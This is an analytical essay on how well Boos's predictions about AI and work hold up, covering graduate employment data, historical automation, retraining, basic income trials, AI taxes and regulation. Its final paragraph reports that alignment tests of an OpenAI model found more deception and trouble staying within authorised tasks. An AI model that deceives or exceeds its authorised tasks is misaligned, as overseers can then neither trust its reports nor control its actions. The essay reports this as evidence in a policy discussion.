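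In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent US graduates in June, July and August 2026 was no worse than in earlier summers. It also had not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. The results were the same when they included people who want a job but have stopped looking.

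The two findings can both be true. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu counted people without work across all occupations. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop affects only the first measure. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment, which would fit both findings. Wilkins (2026) reports in *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* that advertisements for entry-level jobs in New York City point to a very bad market for recent computer science graduates, which would also fit both.

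In Germany it is harder to separate the effects of AI from those of the weak economy. Unemployment among people under 30 has risen by 27 per cent since 2022, more than in the population as a whole, according to Hans Rusinek, who studies organisations at the University of St. Gallen. In *Derzeit tappen viele Organisationen in die Effizienzfalle*, a *Handelsblatt* interview by Merten (2026), he put the rise down mainly to the recession but thought AI was playing a part. Butollo was more sceptical in the 2025 podcast and said that firms often blame AI for cuts they make for other reasons. He also cited the payments company Klarna, which announced that AI would replace 700 jobs and had to take some people back a year later.

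Rusinek objected to Boos's central argument on the grounds that people learn from routine work. When he worked at a consultancy, interns had to take the minutes at meetings. They disliked the task, but it taught them how board members talk and decide, which they needed to know later when they ran such meetings themselves. Now that software can take the minutes, nobody learns from doing it. Boos treated routine work as an obstacle to creativity, but if Rusinek is right, it also gives many people the experience that Boos said all new ideas come from.

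Boos has no recorded comment on these figures, but his earlier statements suggest how he might respond. In 2018 he predicted a painful transition, so some losses would not have surprised him. In 2021 he complained that German firms used AI only to improve what they already had. He would probably say that companies hiring fewer beginners are pocketing the savings, which he had warned them not to do. Rusinek similarly complains that firms use the time AI saves them to produce more emails and presentations.

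This reply is hard to test because it fits any outcome. Job growth would count as proof that Boos was right, and he could blame job losses on firms that ignored his condition. A real test would follow companies that automate heavily and create new work for their employees, and check whether they do better than companies that keep the savings. One candidate is IBM, which, according to Rusinek, has announced that it will triple its entry-level jobs and redesign them. The new recruits are to do less routine work and spend more time checking AI output and working with product and customer teams. IBM's stated reason is that a company without juniors today will have no one to promote later.

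## How society should manage the change: education, income and regulation

Boos's advice to governments and schools comes mostly from his August 2018 interview with Deutsche Telekom. He proposed that Europe decide early what to do about industries that are going to vanish, broaden education, and regulate only when a problem has arisen. He didn't say in the interview who should pay the people whose work disappears, which German politicians were arguing about by the autumn of 2026.

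### How long the last transition took

Boos based his proposals on a comparison of AI with the steam engine. He was optimistic because "we've been through this before", but in his 2019 slides he called the transition "the key challenge" and described the risk as highest in developed economies.

In Britain, where steam power spread first, the transition lasted longer than most working lives. The economic historian Robert Allen found in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages caught up later in the century. Other historians estimate that early wage growth was higher. War and population growth, as well as machines, held wages down. Even as average wages rose, the earnings of cotton handloom weavers more than halved within a generation.

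Between 1920 and 1940, the American telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the country's network. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), found that young women who reached working age after the change were no less likely to have a job, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But those who had been operators when the switches were introduced were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later.

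If AI follows that pattern, Boos was right about the next generation but too optimistic about the present one. So far, US payroll data show a different pattern, with beginners doing worse and experienced workers holding steady. The telephone exchange may also be a poor guide to the effects of AI.

In both cases new tasks appeared that people could do better than machines. Fersen (2026), in *Die Arbeit, die nicht wiederkommt*, argues that this pattern is not guaranteed to continue. Automation pushes people out of old tasks and new tasks bring them back in, but only until machines can do the new tasks more cheaply as well. The investor Albert Wenger, who campaigns for a basic income, gives another reason for doubt in Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen's *We need to stop competing with machines and start complementing them*. Industrial machines needed workers to operate them, he says, whereas one more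 person watching an online video costs nothing extra. That is less true of AI, since every answer from a model uses chips and electricity, but each answer requires hardly any extra labour, which is what matters for jobs.

So the analogy holds only if people keep an advantage somewhere. Boos assumed they would, and the best candidate is work that customers value because a person does it.

### Industries that vanish

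Boos's example of a vanished industry was horse transport. He said cars had replaced horses on the streets within ten years. That may be fair for some big cities, but American farms still had more than ten million horses and mules in 1940. The speed of the change matters to workers such as stable hands, who could have kept working until retirement if it was slow.

Boos wanted society to act before the jobs disappeared, "so that nobody is left behind". He also thought society had a duty to preserve the experience of the workers who held them.

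Germany was just finishing an attempt at this when he spoke. In 2007 politicians, the miners' union and the coal company RAG agreed to end subsidised hard coal mining by 2018, and the last mine closed that December. More than 30,000 people worked in the industry at the start. RAG avoided compulsory redundancies, largely by moving miners between pits and retiring them early, some at 50. This protected their incomes but did much less to keep their expertise in use, since miners who retired early took it out of the workforce.

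AI is harder to plan for. The coal agreement involved one dominant employer, public money and a closing date. AI takes over tasks in nearly every industry at once, and nobody knows when hospitals, for example, will stop needing payroll clerks.

### Philosophy, programming and retraining

Boos considered philosophy as important as programming and thought people needed a broad education to act creatively. Later developments support his decision not to favor programming. According to osna.fm's *German Digital Minister Warns AI Will Rapidly Reshape Germany’s Job Market*, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has written that most program code will now be generated automatically. Young programmers are also among the beginners who have been struggling to find work. The case for philosophy is weaker, because Boos offered no evidence that people who have studied it cope better with automation.

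The evidence for broad education in general is better. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues compared 11 countries in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (2017). People with vocational training found work more easily when young than people with a general education, but were less likely to have a job later in life. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship systems, such as Germany. This supports Boos's argument when looking at a whole career, but it also means that broader schooling could make first jobs, already a problem, even harder to get.

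In 2019 Boos went further, claiming in his slides that specialisation was "no longer career builder #1". He cited a World Economic Forum list of skills expected to grow in importance by 2022, headed by analytical thinking, active learning and creativity. The list doesn't compare the careers of specialists and generalists, so it can't show that specialising pays less than it did. General skills are also hard to sell to an employer without knowledge of its field. An insurer, for example, wants someone who can think critically about insurance.

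By 2021 he had shifted his emphasis to lifelong learning. He told Wohnungswirtschaft heute that technology could play only a supporting role in it, because so much depends on curiosity and human contact. That role is now much larger because language models can explain almost any subject on request, though they can't do much for a 55-year-old who doesn't want to go back to school.

Retraining helps on average, but slowly. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) pooled more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people. The average effect on employment was close to zero soon after a programme ended and became more positive after two to three years, with larger gains from programmes that built skills. Most of these people had lost their jobs for reasons other than AI, and software can also take over the work a course prepares someone for before they have benefited from the training.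 Even when retraining succeeds, a clerk who is training to be a nurse needs an income until the new job starts.

### Basic income

One proposed answer is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no means test or work requirement. UBI appears in the title of Bozesan's undated podcast episode with Boos, *On Radical AI, UBI, Trust & Bias*. The episode notes describe a conversation about "how to structure the future of labor through digital business models", but they don't indicate whether Boos supports or opposes a basic income.

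A basic income would address a gap in Boos's argument, though. He assumed that people would enjoy the time that machines save, but they can only do that if somebody pays them. In April 2026 Semafor reported that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both favoured some version of the idea. A basic income would also be more practical than a benefit for victims of AI, which would require people to prove why they had no work, something a graduate whom no firm had ever hired would struggle to do.

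The obvious objection to a basic income is its cost. Paying €1,200 a month to each of Germany's 83 million residents would cost about €1.2 trillion a year, more than a quarter of the country's economic output. The net cost would be lower, because the payment would replace some benefits and better-off people would return much of it in tax. But most of the money would still go to people who had not lost their jobs, and a clerk who lost a job paying €2,500 a month after tax would get less than half that amount. Critics also say that basic income experiments have not worked as intended, and that nobody yet knows whether large numbers of workers will be displaced.

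One of those experiments took place in Germany. The German Institute for Economic Research (DIW) and the association Mein Grundeinkommen set it up with researchers from the University of Cologne and a Max Planck institute, and about 140,000 private donors paid for it, according to Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen. From June 2021, 107 people received €1,200 a month for three years, and the researchers compared them with 1,580 people who received no payments. All were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had middle incomes.

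DIW published the results in April 2025. The recipients kept working about 40 hours a week, as much as the comparison group. They changed jobs and took up further education more often, were more satisfied with their lives and spent more time with friends and family. That last result slightly supports Boos's hope that people would use their freedom for one another, although the recipients did so without working less.

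A larger American trial found that people did work a little less. Vivalt and colleagues, in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), followed 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a control group. The two results may be consistent. If weekly working hours typically differ by about ten hours between people, a simple comparison of the smaller trial's 107 recipients with 1,580 others has a margin of error of about two hours either way, so it could miss an effect the size of the American one.

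We can learn little from either trial about a society in which machines do most of the work. The recipients could still find jobs, they knew the money would stop, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund the payments.

### Who receives the gains

In March 2026 Wildberger told the *Neue Osnabrücker Zeitung* that "the era in which industry was a job‑making machine is ending", as osna.fm's *Germany’s Digital Minister Warns of AI‑Driven Job Losses* reports. In October he said in a *Tagesspiegel* interview that Germany must tax the very high revenue from AI and could use the money for the restructuring, for example to retrain people for skilled trades or nursing. On the day the interview appeared, he said on television that he wanted growth and was not talking about new taxes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*, quotes both statements and notes that he never gave a rate, tax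 base or timetable.

Wildberger set out his position more fully in a dpa interview on 1 December, published by the Ostfriesen-Zeitung as *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI*. He called the debate about basic income premature. He said Germany first had to use AI to produce growth, then use that growth to help people through the restructuring. He thought growth rates above 4 or 5 per cent were realistic if the country adopted the technology much faster. In his view, the biggest social challenge was getting young people into work. He wanted "another contract" for this but did not say what it would contain.

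The weakness of this plan is that a firm can dismiss clerks in the year it automates their work, while the extra tax revenue may come later or not at all. Growth that comes from machines also does less to fund the welfare state than growth that comes from wages.

Cornelißen explains why the present system in Germany rewards automation even where software is no cheaper than the worker's wage. Social insurance contributions come to about 42 per cent of gross wages, split roughly equally between employer and employee, but none are due on the income software generates. A clerk on €4,000 a month therefore costs her employer about €4,840. If software can do her work for €4,500, which is more than her wage, the firm still saves €340 a month by switching, and the insurance funds lose €1,680.

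He would rather charge firms on their value added, meaning wages plus profits, with a higher rate for those that make large profits with few staff. Firms that retrain their people or move them to other posts would pay less. He would exempt small firms, measuring size by turnover or value added instead of headcount. Otherwise, a law firm that went from 60 people to 20 by automating would escape the levy.

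A tax on profits is better targeted than a tax on "AI revenue", which will be hard to define once almost all software contains a model. But firms can move profits abroad more easily than salaries, as Cornelißen concedes. Experts in *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (Kipper, 2026) warned that an AI tax would threaten medium-sized companies and damage German competitiveness, and a tax on profits would face much the same objection.

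Boos had hoped that AI would make reforms of this size easier. In his 2019 slides, he wrote that a stable system can only optimise, so its flaws, such as unfair pay, grow over time. He thought that fundamental change normally comes only after a disaster, but that with the introduction of AI society could make the same changes without one "if we want". He saw this as a matter of doing it, "not a question of data, policy or capital".

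Who pays for social insurance, however, is a question of policy and capital, and a minister who raised it in October 2026 backed off within a day. But at the government's Digital Summit, Chancellor Friedrich Merz hinted at sympathy for a basic income, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026). Such ideas may be becoming respectable because of AI, well before they become law.

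### Regulation and the fear of AI

Boos told Deutsche Telekom that Europeans think up a problem and then regulate it, which he compared to building walls for things that don't exist. He also preferred a shared set of values to ethics required by law. If a machine acts like a racist, he said, it has copied somebody's behavior, and people should discuss that behavior with each other.

He was right about where such behaviour often comes from. But a prejudiced manager rejects applicants for one post, while software that has learned from that manager's decisions can reject thousands before anyone notices the pattern. Waiting for a problem to appear before regulating means accepting those rejections. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead sets requirements for systems used in areas such as hiring before they have harmed anyone.

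Acting early has drawbacks too. The technology scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody knows yet what needs changing, and by the time people know, change has become slow and expensive. In one interview, Boos wanted society to anticipate the end of whole industries but not harm from machines. One can defend this combination, because an unnecessary retraining scheme wastes money, whereas an unnecessary ban can stop a useful product. The defence is weaker where the harm is severe or hard to undo.

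In a March 2018 interview with Roland Berger, Boos gave his best-known warning about holding AI back. He predicted that if "we" built a wall to keep AI out, refusing self-driving cars and other uses, then within five years "we will no longer be part of the G20", the group of major economies. By "we" he presumably meant Germany or Europe. Germany's continued membership doesn't refute him, because the prediction was conditional and Europe regulated AI without shutting it out. But the prediction was never plausible, because the world's twentieth-largest economy in 2023 was less than a quarter of the size of Germany's, and no country's economy shrinks that much in five years because it lacks self-driving cars.

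Boos was just as impatient with the fear of killer robots, which he called a distraction from the economic changes that people should be discussing. He asked why machines would want to kill anyone. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which its safety chief said fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Reuters article "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026), the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. These problems are far less extreme than killer robots, but they show that an AI system can be unsafe without wanting to harm people.
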